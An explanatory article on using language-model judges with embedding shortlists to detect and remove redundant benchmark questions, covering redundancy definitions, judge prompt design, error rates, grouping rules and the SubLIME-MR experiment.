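# Using a language model as judge to remove redundant benchmark questions, and how far its verdicts can be trusted

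## What makes a benchmark question redundant

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of items, each made up of a question or task and an answer key or set of automatic tests. Researchers run a model on the items, mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and report the share of passes as the model's score. They can then rank several models by score. Large benchmarks hold thousands of items and each run takes computing time, so researchers often use only a subset.

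Many benchmarks contain items that repeat one another. One way to find repeats to remove is to shortlist similar items automatically and have a language model, the judge, decide which pairs are redundant. (Language models are also called judges when they grade other models' answers.) Checking whether the judge is right requires a definition of "redundant", and researchers use at least two, which classify some pairs differently.

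### Overlap in text and overlap in results

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, gave a formula for each. Their paper presents EssenceBench, a method for shrinking benchmarks.

Text redundancy is overlap between items in wording or meaning. To measure it, Wang and colleagues pass the text $x_i$ of each item through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The text redundancy of two items is the inner product of their lists, that is, the sum of the entry-by-entry products:

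$$R_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle \mathrm{Emb}(x_i), \mathrm{Emb}(x_j) \rangle$$

If every list has length one, the usual convention, identical texts get a value of 1 and unrelated texts a much lower one.

Response redundancy is overlap in which models pass and which fail. (Wang and colleagues call it ranking redundancy.) Here each item has a list $r_i$ with one entry per tested model, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the redundancy of two items is the correlation between their lists:

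$$R_{\text{ranking}}(i,j) = \rho(r_i, r_j)$$

With four models, the correlation between two items is 1 if models 1 and 2 pass both and models 3 and 4 fail both. It is 0 if only models 1 and 2 pass one item and only models 1 and 3 pass the other, and the results on one item then don't help predict the results on the other. If all four models pass an item, or all four fail it, the correlation is undefined because the results don't vary. This definition therefore doesn't cover very easy or very hard items.

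Both quantities extend from pairs to single items by averaging over the other $N-1$ items in the benchmark:

$$R_{\text{text}}(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{\text{text}}(i,j), \qquad R_{\text{ranking}}(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\rho(r_i, r_j)|$$

Averaging again over all items gives a figure for the whole benchmark. Because the response version uses an absolute value, an item whose results are exactly the reverse of another's counts as fully redundant with it, which makes sense if redundancy means predictability. To remove duplicates, EssenceBench returns to comparing pairs, using two thresholds instead of a judge. It goes through the benchmark in order and discards an item if either quantity, measured against any earlier item, exceeds its threshold.

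Two items can have response redundancy without text redundancy. In one pair from Wang and colleagues, the first word problem is about two friends pooling silver and gold pesos, and the second is about the points a student earns on a history test with differently weighted sections. The texts share almost nothing, yet the models' results on them are very similar, probably because both problems need several steps of proportional arithmetic.

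Questions can also have similar text but produce different results. The clearest examples are in RedundantQA, a small test set that Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi built for *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) to expose errors in similarity measures. Each group in it contains a reference question, two paraphrases with the same answer, and two look-alikes with a different answer. For "Who was the first president of the United States?", one look-alike is "Who was the first vice president of the United States?" The two questions differ by one word, but a model may well answer the first correctly (Washington) and get the second (Adams) wrong.

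Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a range of similarity measures on these sets. Counting shared word pairs matched the reference to its look-alikes at a rate of 53.7% and to its true paraphrases at 4.5%. Correlating the models' confidence in the correct answer, which is close to the response measure above, matched look-alikes at 1.7% and paraphrases at 47.5%. Comparing results across models therefore rarely matches questions that merely look alike, but it misses about half of the real paraphrases. Questions with the same meaning don't always get the same results, and *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that rewording benchmark questions lowered the models' scores, though the benchmarks stayed reasonably useful for comparing models.

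Response redundancy also depends on which models are tested, not only on the items. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compares scores on two whole benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories). With the questions unchanged, the scores correlate at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Text redundancy depends on the choice of embedding model, but it does not change when another model is tested.

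### Where to draw the line

A judge comparing two questions needs a rule for how similar they must be to count as redundant. From strictest to loosest, the rule could require an exact copy, a paraphrase, the same problem with new numbers, the same skill in a new setting, or only the same topic.

Even the first step, identifying copies, needs some care. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a collection drawn from Taiwanese examinations, treats two questions as copies if they have the same text and the same answer options, in any order. That rule yields 31,312 groups of duplicates. In an outside dataset, the same team first compared the letters of the correct answers and found 322 apparent contradictions between answer keys. When they compared the answer texts instead, only one contradiction remained, because the other 321 came from shuffled options.

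Exam questions are often duplicated because examiners reuse them. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in many years of one teacher examination, over 30% of the questions also appeared in another year. Questions are also duplicated between benchmarks. *Video-Index* (2026), a survey of tests for video understanding, lists 345 verbatim and 412 near-duplicate question pairs.

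Further along the scale, whether a question counts as redundant depends more on the rule than on the data. Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "Pens cost 3 euros each. Mia buys 4 and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get?" The answer is 8 euros. The benchmark also contains the four variants below.

| Variant | Text | Answer | Duplicates if the line falls here |
|---|---|---|---|
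| Exact copy | The same text | 8 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | "Mia hands over a 20-euro note for four pens at 3 euros apiece. What does she get back?" | 8 | 2 |
| New numbers | "Pens cost 7 euros each. Mia buys 5 and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change does she get?" | 15 | 3 |
| Same skill | "A tank holds 90 litres. A pump removes 12 litres a minute for 5 minutes. How much is left?" | 30 | 4 |

The same five items contain either one duplicate or four, depending on how loosely "duplicate" is defined. If the definition were loosened further to include questions that share only a topic, every arithmetic question in the benchmark would be a duplicate of every other, and the rule would be useless.

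Published rules differ this much. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark that generates engineering problems from templates, counts two problems from one template as near-duplicates only if they share their wording and their numbers are within 5% of each other. In the pens example, that rule catches only the exact copy. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instructs a question-writing model to treat a question as a near-duplicate if it tests the same concept, uses the same main method, or follows the same reasoning pattern, whatever the wording and numbers. That rule catches all four. Neither rule is wrong, because a question generator loses little by rejecting some new questions as duplicates, whereas someone deleting items from a finished benchmark loses data with every false match.

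What the benchmark measures should settle some of these cases. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, counts two purchase orders on the same printed form as duplicates even though the entries differ, because the task is to name the type of document and the form alone shows the type. The audit's concern is overlap between training and test data, not repeats within a test. By the same reasoning, changing the numbers in a question creates a new item if the benchmark tests calculation, but hardly does so if it tests whether a model can set up the problem.

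Some pairs do not fit anywhere on the scale. Wang and colleagues illustrate text redundancy with two puzzles about the lockers of Timothy, Zack and Peter, with the same ratios between the sizes. In one, the solver is given the size of Peter's locker and must find Timothy's; in the other, the reverse. The researchers call such items semantically equivalent, but a stricter reader could object that one needs multiplication and the other division.

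Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define duplicates by function, which handles such cases better than a scale of resemblance. They were looking for copies of test items in training data, a related problem, and they count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By this definition, a general problem covers its special cases, but they need not cover it. If the same definition were used to remove questions within a benchmark, it would matter which one you delete when one item covers another.

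### Cost and weight

The most obvious reason to care about redundant questions is the cost of running them. According to Wang and colleagues, running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, through all the tasks of the OpenCompass evaluation suite often takes about 1,000 hours of GPU time. Any of that time spent on a question whose result could have been predicted from another question is wasted.

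The other reason is that repeated content gets extra weight. A benchmark score weights every item equally, so content that appears four times counts four times. Suppose a benchmark has ten items and four of them are the pen question: the original, a copy and two paraphrases. Model A passes all four and two of the other six, scoring 60%. Model B fails all four but passes five of the other six, scoring 50%. Deleting the three repeats leaves seven items, of which A passes three (43%) and B passes five (71%). The ranking reverses because A's lead came from counting the pen question four times.

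Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, calls such repeats clones and proposes that they share their weight, so that adding another clone doesn't increase their total weight. Most of the evidence that repeats matter in practice comes from whole benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, added copies of existing benchmarks to a pool of 148 and recomputed a ranking of 354 model configurations. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight, and by 0.63 when similar benchmarks shared weight. For single questions, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that accounting for correlated results between questions can change model rankings on major benchmarks, and that similarity in meaning explains part of the correlation.

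Repeated text accounts for only part of the redundancy in benchmarks. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averages six benchmarks, Sha and Zhao found that scores on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects) correlate at 0.96, so the average counts nearly the same signal twice. A judge looking for repeated questions would help little here, because the two benchmarks produce similar results from mostly different questions.

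Repeated questions can be worth keeping. Ailem and colleagues point out that the right mix of items depends on what a model is for. If half of a shop's customers ask about change from a 20-euro note, a benchmark for that shop should probably give the question a lot of weight. Lin and Lin add that a related test can provide a new measurement as well as extra emphasis.

### Compression or repair

In the pen example, was the old ranking right or the new one? The answer decides what kind of operation the deletion was. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, separate compression from repair. Compression tries to reproduce the full benchmark's result from fewer items. If $T$ is the score or ranking from all items and $S$ the estimate from the subset, the aim is

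$$d(S, T) \leq \varepsilon$$

at a lower cost than the full run, where $d$ measures the difference between the two results and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept. Repair gives up the old result as a target. It removes items because they distort the score, and it may legitimately change both scores and rankings.

Removing duplicates can be compression or repair, and the only difference may be how the remaining questions are weighted. If the seven items from the example are kept and the surviving pen question counts four times, model A again gets 60% and model B 50%, with seven runs each instead of ten. This is compression, and it is exact as long as the models answer the repeats alike. If the pen question counts only once, the same deletion is a repair.

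The two need different tests of success. For compression, Ling and colleagues recommend reporting the error and bias of the estimated scores, and checking rankings for reversals among close models as well as for overall correlation. The number of items needed depends on whether one wants to recover the scores or the ranking. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew random subsets, without looking for duplicates, from 18 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. On average, half of the items or fewer were enough for a ranking that correlated with the original at 0.95, but predicting the scores to a comparable standard took over 90%. Ranking stronger models took more items.

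Agreement with the old ranking proves very little about a repaired benchmark, because the old ranking is itself in doubt. Ling and colleagues ask researchers to validate a repaired benchmark as a new one. SMART, a 2025 filtering method, is one borderline case. It reports scores on its filtered subset without converting them into estimates of the full score, which resembles repair, but the survey classifies it as compression because its developers checked that the subset preserves the original order of the models.

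Repairing a benchmark by deleting questions also depends on whether the judge's individual verdicts are correct. The standard measures of this are precision, recall and F1. Precision $P$ is the share of pairs the judge flags for removal that are actually redundant. Recall $R$ is the share of redundant pairs that the judge flags. F1 combines the two as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

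A judge's precision, recall and F1 all depend on which kinds of overlap the human labellers count as redundant. Suppose a judge compares the pen question with its four variants and flags the copy, the paraphrase and the version with new numbers. If the human labels stop at paraphrase, its precision is 2/3, its recall 1 and its F1 0.80. If the labels extend to shared skill, the same verdicts have a precision of 1, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86. Spiesberger and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they checked their judge, which compared training data with test items, against 190 hand-labelled examples. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent. Among competitive-programming problems, it missed 30.4% of the pairs labelled as subsets, which overlap only partially. A judge's recall on a real benchmark will therefore depend heavily on how many of the repeats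 are partial.

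## Finding similar questions and asking the judge about them

A judge cannot realistically compare every question in a large benchmark with every other. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has 14,042 test questions and therefore about 98.6 million pairs. The usual way round this takes six steps:

1. Turn each item into an embedding.
2. Find each item's nearest neighbours, meaning the items with the most similar embeddings.
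3. Send each item and neighbour to the judge as a candidate pair.
4. Read the verdict out of the judge's reply.
5. Put matching items into groups.
6. Choose one item per group to keep and delete the others.

With five neighbours per item, MMLU has at most 70,210 candidate pairs, and fewer in practice because two items are often each other's neighbours.

Published work covers separate parts of this procedure. The benchmark developers discussed below removed duplicates without a judge, usually by deleting any question whose similarity to another exceeded a cut-off. The two teams with a detailed judging procedure used it to look for copies of test items in training data. They had little need for steps 5 and 6, because the training item is always the one to delete.

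### Building the shortlist

The standard measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is the inner product from the formula for text redundancy, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths, so it equals the inner product when both embeddings have length one.

The main setting is how many neighbours to judge for each item. In their search of training data, Spiesberger and colleagues took candidates from the top 0.1% of training items by cosine similarity. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, that share would be ten neighbours per item. They judged 100 candidates per test item from each of five training datasets. Searching that far down the list mattered a lot for CodeForces, a set of competitive-programming problems, where only 28.4% had a duplicate as their closest match but 75.9% had one among the closest 100. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises,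 the closest match was a duplicate about 90% of the time.

A benchmark is much smaller than a training corpus, so retrieving fewer neighbours for each question should be enough. But with only five neighbours per question, some pairs in a group of twenty copies are never sent to the judge, and these missing pairs cause problems when the questions are grouped.

Questions can be compared with or without their answer options. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* does both and counts a match on either as a duplicate. It uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, and two texts match if they score above 90 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Including the options can make different questions look like duplicates. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and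 colleagues, 2023) gives two MMLU questions on group theory that string matching wrongly pairs. Each presents two statements and offers the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True", but the two questions are about different theorems.

### What word overlap and embeddings miss

Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of comparison in *LegalBench.PT*, a benchmark of Portuguese law. They had GPT-4o turn real law exams into multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions, and showed it each exam question twice so that it would cover long answers fully. Many of the generated questions repeated one another.

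Their word-overlap filter uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the two questions have $m$ and $n$ words, ROUGE-L precision and recall are $L/m$ and $L/n$. (These describe shared words and have nothing to do with the precision and recall of a judge.) The filter takes the smaller value:

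$$\min\left(\frac{L}{m}, \frac{L}{n}\right) = \frac{L}{\max(m,n)}$$

Canaverde and colleagues set the cut-offs by hand, between 0.70 and 0.85 depending on the question types. For two multiple-choice questions of the same type, compared without their options, the cut-off is 0.75.

This filter makes the wrong decision on both variants of the pen question. The original has 20 words, counting "20-euro" as one. The version with new numbers also has 20 words and differs in three of them, so it scores 17/20 = 0.85 and the filter deletes it. The paraphrase asks for exactly the same thing as the original but shares seven words with it in the same order ("Mia", "a", "20-euro", "note", "does", "she", "get"), so it scores 7/20 = 0.35 and the filter keeps it.

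The gap also appears in real data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard filters, most of them based on matching strings of words or characters, on the duplicate pairs their own search had confirmed. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Word and character measures can also match short texts that are unrelated. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) describes screening 420 new questions against existing benchmarks. One measure paired a puzzle about continuing the Fibonacci sequence with the arithmetic question "8 + 8 ÷ 2 + 2 =", and that measure alone raised the number of supposed MMLU duplicates from 1 to 17.

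Embeddings handle paraphrases much better, so LegalBench.PT has a second filter that deletes one of two questions if the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches 0.80. The two filters and a rule against questions that cite specific laws by number cut the benchmark from 10,951 questions to 4,723.

FLAME, the question generator in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, uses a stricter cut-off of 0.90. It embeds each question together with its correct answer and compares the result with the questions already kept from the same textbook chapter. This removed about 13% of the accepted questions in corporate finance and about 3% in machine learning. The writing model already had instructions to avoid near-duplicates, under the very broad definition described earlier, but they weren't enough. The counts don't show whether corporate finance produced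 more real repeats or just has a narrower vocabulary.

Embeddings miss small differences that change the answer, such as the one between the first president and the first vice president. They also place questions built from the same template close together. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned version of a factual-knowledge benchmark, found 119 questions in the original that ask for the founding dates of different Colombian municipalities. The dates differ, and a model that knows one may not know another, so a judge with a strict definition of redundancy would keep all 119. *SimpleQA Verified* aimed for variety and treated such questions as too similar at a cosine similarity of 0.77.

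Cut-offs of 0.77, 0.80 and 0.90 can't be compared directly, because different embedding models spread their similarities differently. Even with a single embedding model, no one cut-off works for every subject. Yang and colleagues compared questions within each subject and found that 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but would miss rephrased questions in sociology, while 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with MMLU, where many items are naturally alike, and loosened their thresholds to avoid deleting too much.

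Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often question pairs with a given cosine similarity were duplicates, according to their judge. The rate was under 1% below a similarity of about 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. Even among the most similar pairs, then, 15–40% were not duplicates. An embedding search is good at discarding pairs that obviously don't match, but the rest need another check.

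### The LLM decontaminator

The two-step design of searching and then judging comes from Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator. They built it to find test items in training data, where rephrased copies can inflate a model's score. For each test item, the program uses embeddings to retrieve the $k$ most similar training items. It then puts the test item and each retrieved item into a prompt template for a strong model such as GPT-4, which returns True if the training item may be a rephrasing of the test item and False otherwise.

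One of the searches comes close to looking for repeats within a benchmark, because it compared the training and test parts of MATH. The decontaminator found training-set versions of 79 test problems, or 1.58% of the test part. For example, the test problem "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" has a training-set counterpart about how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

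To compare methods, Yang and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts from three MMLU subjects. Half paired a question with a rephrased version of itself, in English or translated into Chinese, and half were random pairs. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | US history, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
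| Ten words in a row shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA), cut-off 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Embeddings (multilingual), cut-off 0.5 | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

In four of the table's six columns, one of the embedding models had a higher F1 than the decontaminator, contrary to a blog post about the tool by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, which said it had the highest F1 in all cases. The decontaminator was more consistent, though. Its F1 never fell below 0.94, while each embedding model did badly in at least one column.

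The non-matching pairs were random, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to reuse these numbers, because two random questions are easy to tell apart. In practice, the judge only sees pairs that the embedding search found similar, and most of those may not be duplicates.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of true duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of other pairs. On a test with 100 duplicates and 100 other pairs, it makes 90 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.92. If the same judge is given 10,000 candidate pairs, of which 500 are duplicates, it makes 450 correct flags and 475 wrong ones. Precision drops to 0.49, meaning more than half of the flagged pairs are mistakes, and F1 drops to 0.63. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the judge is as accurate on similar pairs as on random ones.

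Yang and colleagues also found a kind of pair that a True-or-False verdict doesn't settle, and they left open whether such pairs count as contamination. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In another, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half one person's age and twice another's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages.

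### A judge that names the relationship

Three years later, the pipeline of Spiesberger and colleagues has the same two steps, but its judge gives a more detailed answer. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, returns a yes-or-no label, an explanation, a relationship type and a confidence score from 0 (a 50-50 guess) to 1 (certain). For the Python exercises there are five types:

| Type | Meaning | Duplicate? |
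|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nearly identical wording | Yes |
| Equivalent | The same task in other words | Yes |
| Subset | The test task is part of the training task | Yes |
| Superset | The training task is only part of the test task | No |
| Unrelated | Different tasks | No |

For competitive programming, the prompt adds a sixth type, "related", for problems that share a key insight or a component.

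A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecks the pairs that the first judge flagged. It judges whether the training problem provides significant insight needed for a major part of the test problem. Its prompt includes the first judge's reasoning, with a warning that it may be wrong. Since the second model sees only flagged pairs, it can remove flags but not add them, so this step should raise precision and may lower recall but can't raise it. The first judge's reasoning may also sway the second model, which makes the second check less independent than it looks.

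For removing questions within a benchmark, the relationship type is probably the most useful part of this output, because the five types let users decide what counts as redundant after the judge has run. Someone who deletes every question marked "exact", "equivalent" or "subset" and later finds that too aggressive can restore the subsets without any new verdicts. If the judge had returned only True or False, they would have to run all the pairs again.

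Judging at this scale is expensive, but a smaller model can take over some of the work. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models, each on about 13,000 of the judge's verdicts. On new pairs, the small models agreed with the judge 96.8% of the time for the Python exercises and 95.3% for competitive programming, but they missed 11% and 16%, respectively, of the pairs the judge had called duplicates. They also learn the judge's mistakes, so high agreement doesn't show whether the judge was right.

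### Writing the judge's instructions

A short prompt for finding repeats within a benchmark could look like this:

```text
Below are two questions from the same benchmark.
Choose the label that describes how they are related.

SAME: both ask for the same thing; only the wording differs.
NUMBERS: the steps are the same; only numbers or names differ.
FIRST_COVERS: solving question 1 includes solving question 2,
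  but not the reverse.
SECOND_COVERS: solving question 2 includes solving question 1,
  but not the reverse.
DIFFERENT: anything else, including questions that share only
  a topic or a general method.

Question 1: {text of the first item}
Question 2: {text of the second item}

Explain your choice in one sentence.
Then write the label alone on the last line.
```

A program reads the last line of the judge's reply. If that line doesn't contain one of the five labels, the program can send the pair again. If that fails too, keeping both items is safer. Spiesberger and colleagues avoid most such failures by requiring a fixed data format. A format with several fields also lets the program check for contradictions, such as a pair marked both "duplicate" and "unrelated".

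The definition of "same" matters more than anything else in the prompt. Spiesberger and colleagues used two. For the Python exercises, the judge compares the tasks and counts mathematically equivalent ones as duplicates, such as adding the numbers from 1 to $n$ and adding them from $n$ down to 1. For competitive programming, the judge decides whether seeing one problem could help solve the other. A shared trick is enough, but a shared common technique is not. This second definition makes sense for studying what models pick up in training. If it were used to remove duplicates from a benchmark, it could eliminate all but one of the problems that rely on a particular trick, even if they are otherwise quite different.

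If the judge rates similarity on a scale from 1 to 10, someone still has to pick a cut-off, which is the problem the judge was meant to solve, even though the scale looks more informative than a few labels. Graded categories can also go wrong. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), several judges compared a model's answers from before and after repeated passages were removed from its source documents, and rated each difference as equivalent, minor or material. The judges tended to rate mere rephrasings as material, and a human annotator had to review every pair that a majority of them had put in that category. The study compared answers, not benchmark questions, but a judge with the same tendency would leave in the benchmark the paraphrases it is supposed to remove.

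Showing the judge the answer key helps it recognise questions that look alike but ask different things. If one answer is "Washington" and the other is "Adams", the two questions can't both be asking who the first president was. But answer keys contain mistakes. If two paraphrases have different keys, one of the keys is probably wrong, and a judge given both may label the questions as different. Hiding the answers from the judge and comparing them afterwards with a program avoids this. If the judge labels a pair SAME but the answers differ, a person then checks whether the verdict or a key is wrong.

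For programming tasks, the answer is a piece of code, and two correct programs for the same task can look very different. The prompt for the Python exercises therefore tells the judge to ignore any solutions and compare only the tasks. The second-pass prompt instead asks the stronger model to consider how both problems are solved, because its purpose is to find problems that share an insight.

The order of the two questions can also affect the verdict. Swapping them should turn FIRST_COVERS into SECOND_COVERS, and vice versa, and leave the other labels unchanged. Any other result is an order effect, meaning that the verdict depended on which question came first. Spiesberger and colleagues always put the test item first, which is reasonable when comparing test items with training data, but their results can't be used to detect an order effect. Two items from the same benchmark have no natural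 order, so it is worth asking the judge about each pair in both orders.

In the earlier example with 10,000 candidate pairs, deleting only when both orders give a yes would leave 405 correct flags and about 24 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 0.49 to 0.94, while recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. These figures assume that errors in the two orders are independent, but a pair that is confusing in one order is probably confusing in the other, so the real gain in precision would be smaller.

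Repeated runs with the questions in the same order measure the randomness in the judge's replies. Spiesberger and colleagues used a setting that lets the judge's output vary, and ran each verdict in a sample ten times. They report the agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. It was 0.90 for the Python exercises and 0.78 for competitive programming. The judge often confused "exact" with "equivalent", which lowers the agreement on labels but doesn't affect the decision, since both count as duplicates. Because the judge could make the same mistake in all ten runs, the team also compared its verdicts with hand-labelled pairs.

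### Grouping the pairs when verdicts don't fit together

The judge's output is a list of pairs, but the person cleaning the benchmark needs to know which items to delete. That is easy if every item in a group matches every other. Often they don't. Take three questions about a rectangular garden, 6 metres long and 4 metres wide:

- **A:** What is its area? (24 square metres)
- **B:** What are its area and its perimeter? (24 square metres and 20 metres)
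- **C:** What is its perimeter? (20 metres)

If a pair counts as a match whenever one question covers the other, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, because knowing how to calculate an area doesn't help with a perimeter. All three verdicts are correct, yet the questions can't be put into one group where every pair matches.

Different grouping rules lead to different benchmarks:

| Rule | What survives |
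|---|---|
| Any chain of matches forms a group | One item. If it is A, the benchmark no longer has a question on perimeter |
| Every pair in a group must match | Two items, because either A or C ends up in a group of its own |
| Go through the items in order and delete any that matches an item already kept | A and C if A comes first; only B if B comes first |
| Go through the items in order and delete any that matches an earlier item, kept or not | In the order A, B, C, only A |

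The last two rules look almost identical, and the difference is easy to overlook in a program. If the questions come in the order A, B, C, and C matches B but not A, both rules delete B because it matches A. The first rule then compares C only with A and keeps it. The second also compares C with B, even though B has been deleted, and so deletes C. FLAME compares each question only with those already kept. LegalBench.PT likewise excludes deleted questions from all further comparisons.

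Chaining is also the rule most vulnerable to a wrong verdict. Suppose a benchmark contains two unrelated questions, each in five versions, and the judge correctly matches all the versions of each. If it also falsely matches a version of one question with a version of the other, chaining merges all ten items into a single group and keeps only one, so one of the two questions disappears. Comparing each item only with those already kept would still leave one version of each question, whatever order the items were processed in.

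Requiring every pair to match is the most cautious rule, but the judge may never have seen A and C together, because neither was among the other's nearest neighbours. Before splitting a group, it makes sense to ask the judge about any missing pairs, rather than count them as a "no", and to ask again about any "no" that contradicts the other verdicts. There are usually few such pairs compared with the original shortlist. If A and C still don't match, as in the garden example, the items overlap only in part, and a grouping rule can't settle what to do about that.

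Choosing which questions to keep then matters more than how they are grouped. In the garden example, keeping only B still tests both skills, but a model that gets the area right and the perimeter wrong now fails the whole question. Keeping A and C scores the two skills separately but requires one more question.

Published benchmarks choose which questions to keep in other ways. FLAME keeps whichever question came first. LegalBench.PT shuffles its questions before comparing them, so that deletions don't fall mainly on one question type. SimpleQA Verified first removed similar questions by embedding, then compared the remaining ones by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and a person reviewed every pair with a similarity above 0.4. It favors questions that leading models find difficult. Keeping the harder question makes the benchmark better at separating strong models, but it also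 makes the benchmark's contents depend on which models were available at the time.

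## Testing whether models treat the flagged questions alike

If two questions are redundant, a model that passes one should usually pass the other. Anyone who has the results of several models can check this without knowing how the judge reached its verdicts. The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of pass or fail results on which paired items agree. For a set $P$ of flagged pairs and $m$ tested models, it is

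$$M = \frac{1}{|P|\,m}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[r_{ik} = r_{jk}]$$

where $r_{ik}$ is 1 if model $k$ passes item $i$ and 0 if it fails, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. If 14 of 19 models get the same result on both items of a pair, the pair's match rate is 74%.

Only one published experiment seems to have run this check on pairs of benchmark questions that a language model had flagged as redundant. It dates from June 2024 and used GPT-4, which is far behind current judges. But most of the experiment's problems are in its design, so a better judge wouldn't fix them.

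### The SubLIME-MR experiment

Xu, Saranathan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models and Text-to-Image Models*, presented SubLIME, a set of methods from Hewlett Packard Labs for drawing small subsets from benchmarks. An extension called SubLIME-MR looks for items that repeat across benchmarks. The team tried it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of Python programming problems, in three steps:

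1. A semantic search shortlists pairs of similar problems, one from each benchmark.
2. A profiler runs the code for each problem on its test data and records running time and memory use. Pairs that differ count as non-redundant and drop out.
3. GPT-4 reads both problems with their solutions and compares them on points such as approach, complexity, code structure and edge cases. It then gives a similarity score from 0 to 5, with a justification.

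The team ran 19 models on both benchmarks and calculated the match rate after each step. The last two columns below are not in the paper but follow from its figures, if every pair counts equally.

| Step | Pairs left | Match rate | Pairs dropped | Implied match rate of dropped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic search | 1,285 | 38.5% | – | – |
| Running time and memory | 673 | 57.6% | 612 | 17.5% |
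| GPT-4 review | 499 | 70.9% | 174 | 19.5% |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether removing the repeats helps a subset reproduce the full ranking. They drew subsets from both benchmarks and left out MBPP items that repeated something in the HumanEval subset. On each benchmark, a model's win rate was $(m - \text{rank})/(m - 1)$, where $m$ is the number of models, so the best of the 19 models got 1 and the worst got 0. They ranked the models by their average win rate and correlated the result with the ranking from the full benchmarks. For a given number of items, subsets without the repeats generally came closer to the full ranking than subsets drawn from each benchmark separately. This held whether they sampled by clusters of similar text or by text quality. The comparison is fair because it holds the number of items constant, but the paper shows the gain only in a graph and doesn't give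 a figure for it.

The team listed as a limitation that the redundancy analysis is expensive to scale in its current form. This seems plausible, because every candidate pair requires profiling two programs, and each pair that survives also needs a long GPT-4 review.

The paper doesn't name the 19 models, so readers can't tell whether they included GPT-4 or a closely related model. It also doesn't state which similarity score counted as redundant. It reports no human check of GPT-4's scores, so the match rate is the main evidence that the verdicts were right.

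The 2025 version of *SubLIME*, presented at the ACL conference by Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, omits the GPT-4 review and the removal of questions across benchmarks. It uses a small neural network to predict how well a subset will preserve the full ranking, using measures of the questions' text and results from 5 to 20 models. Neither HumanEval nor MBPP is among its ten benchmarks. The paper gives no reason for the change, so the omission isn't evidence that the step failed. But the survey by Ling and colleagues cites only the 2025 version, and the older experiment has had little follow-up.

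### What the filters threw out

The match rates implied by the table are odd. The 673 pairs that reached GPT-4 matched 57.6% of the time, equivalent to about 388 perfectly matching pairs. The 499 pairs that GPT-4 kept account for about 354 of these. That leaves about 34 for the 174 rejected pairs, a match rate of about 19%.

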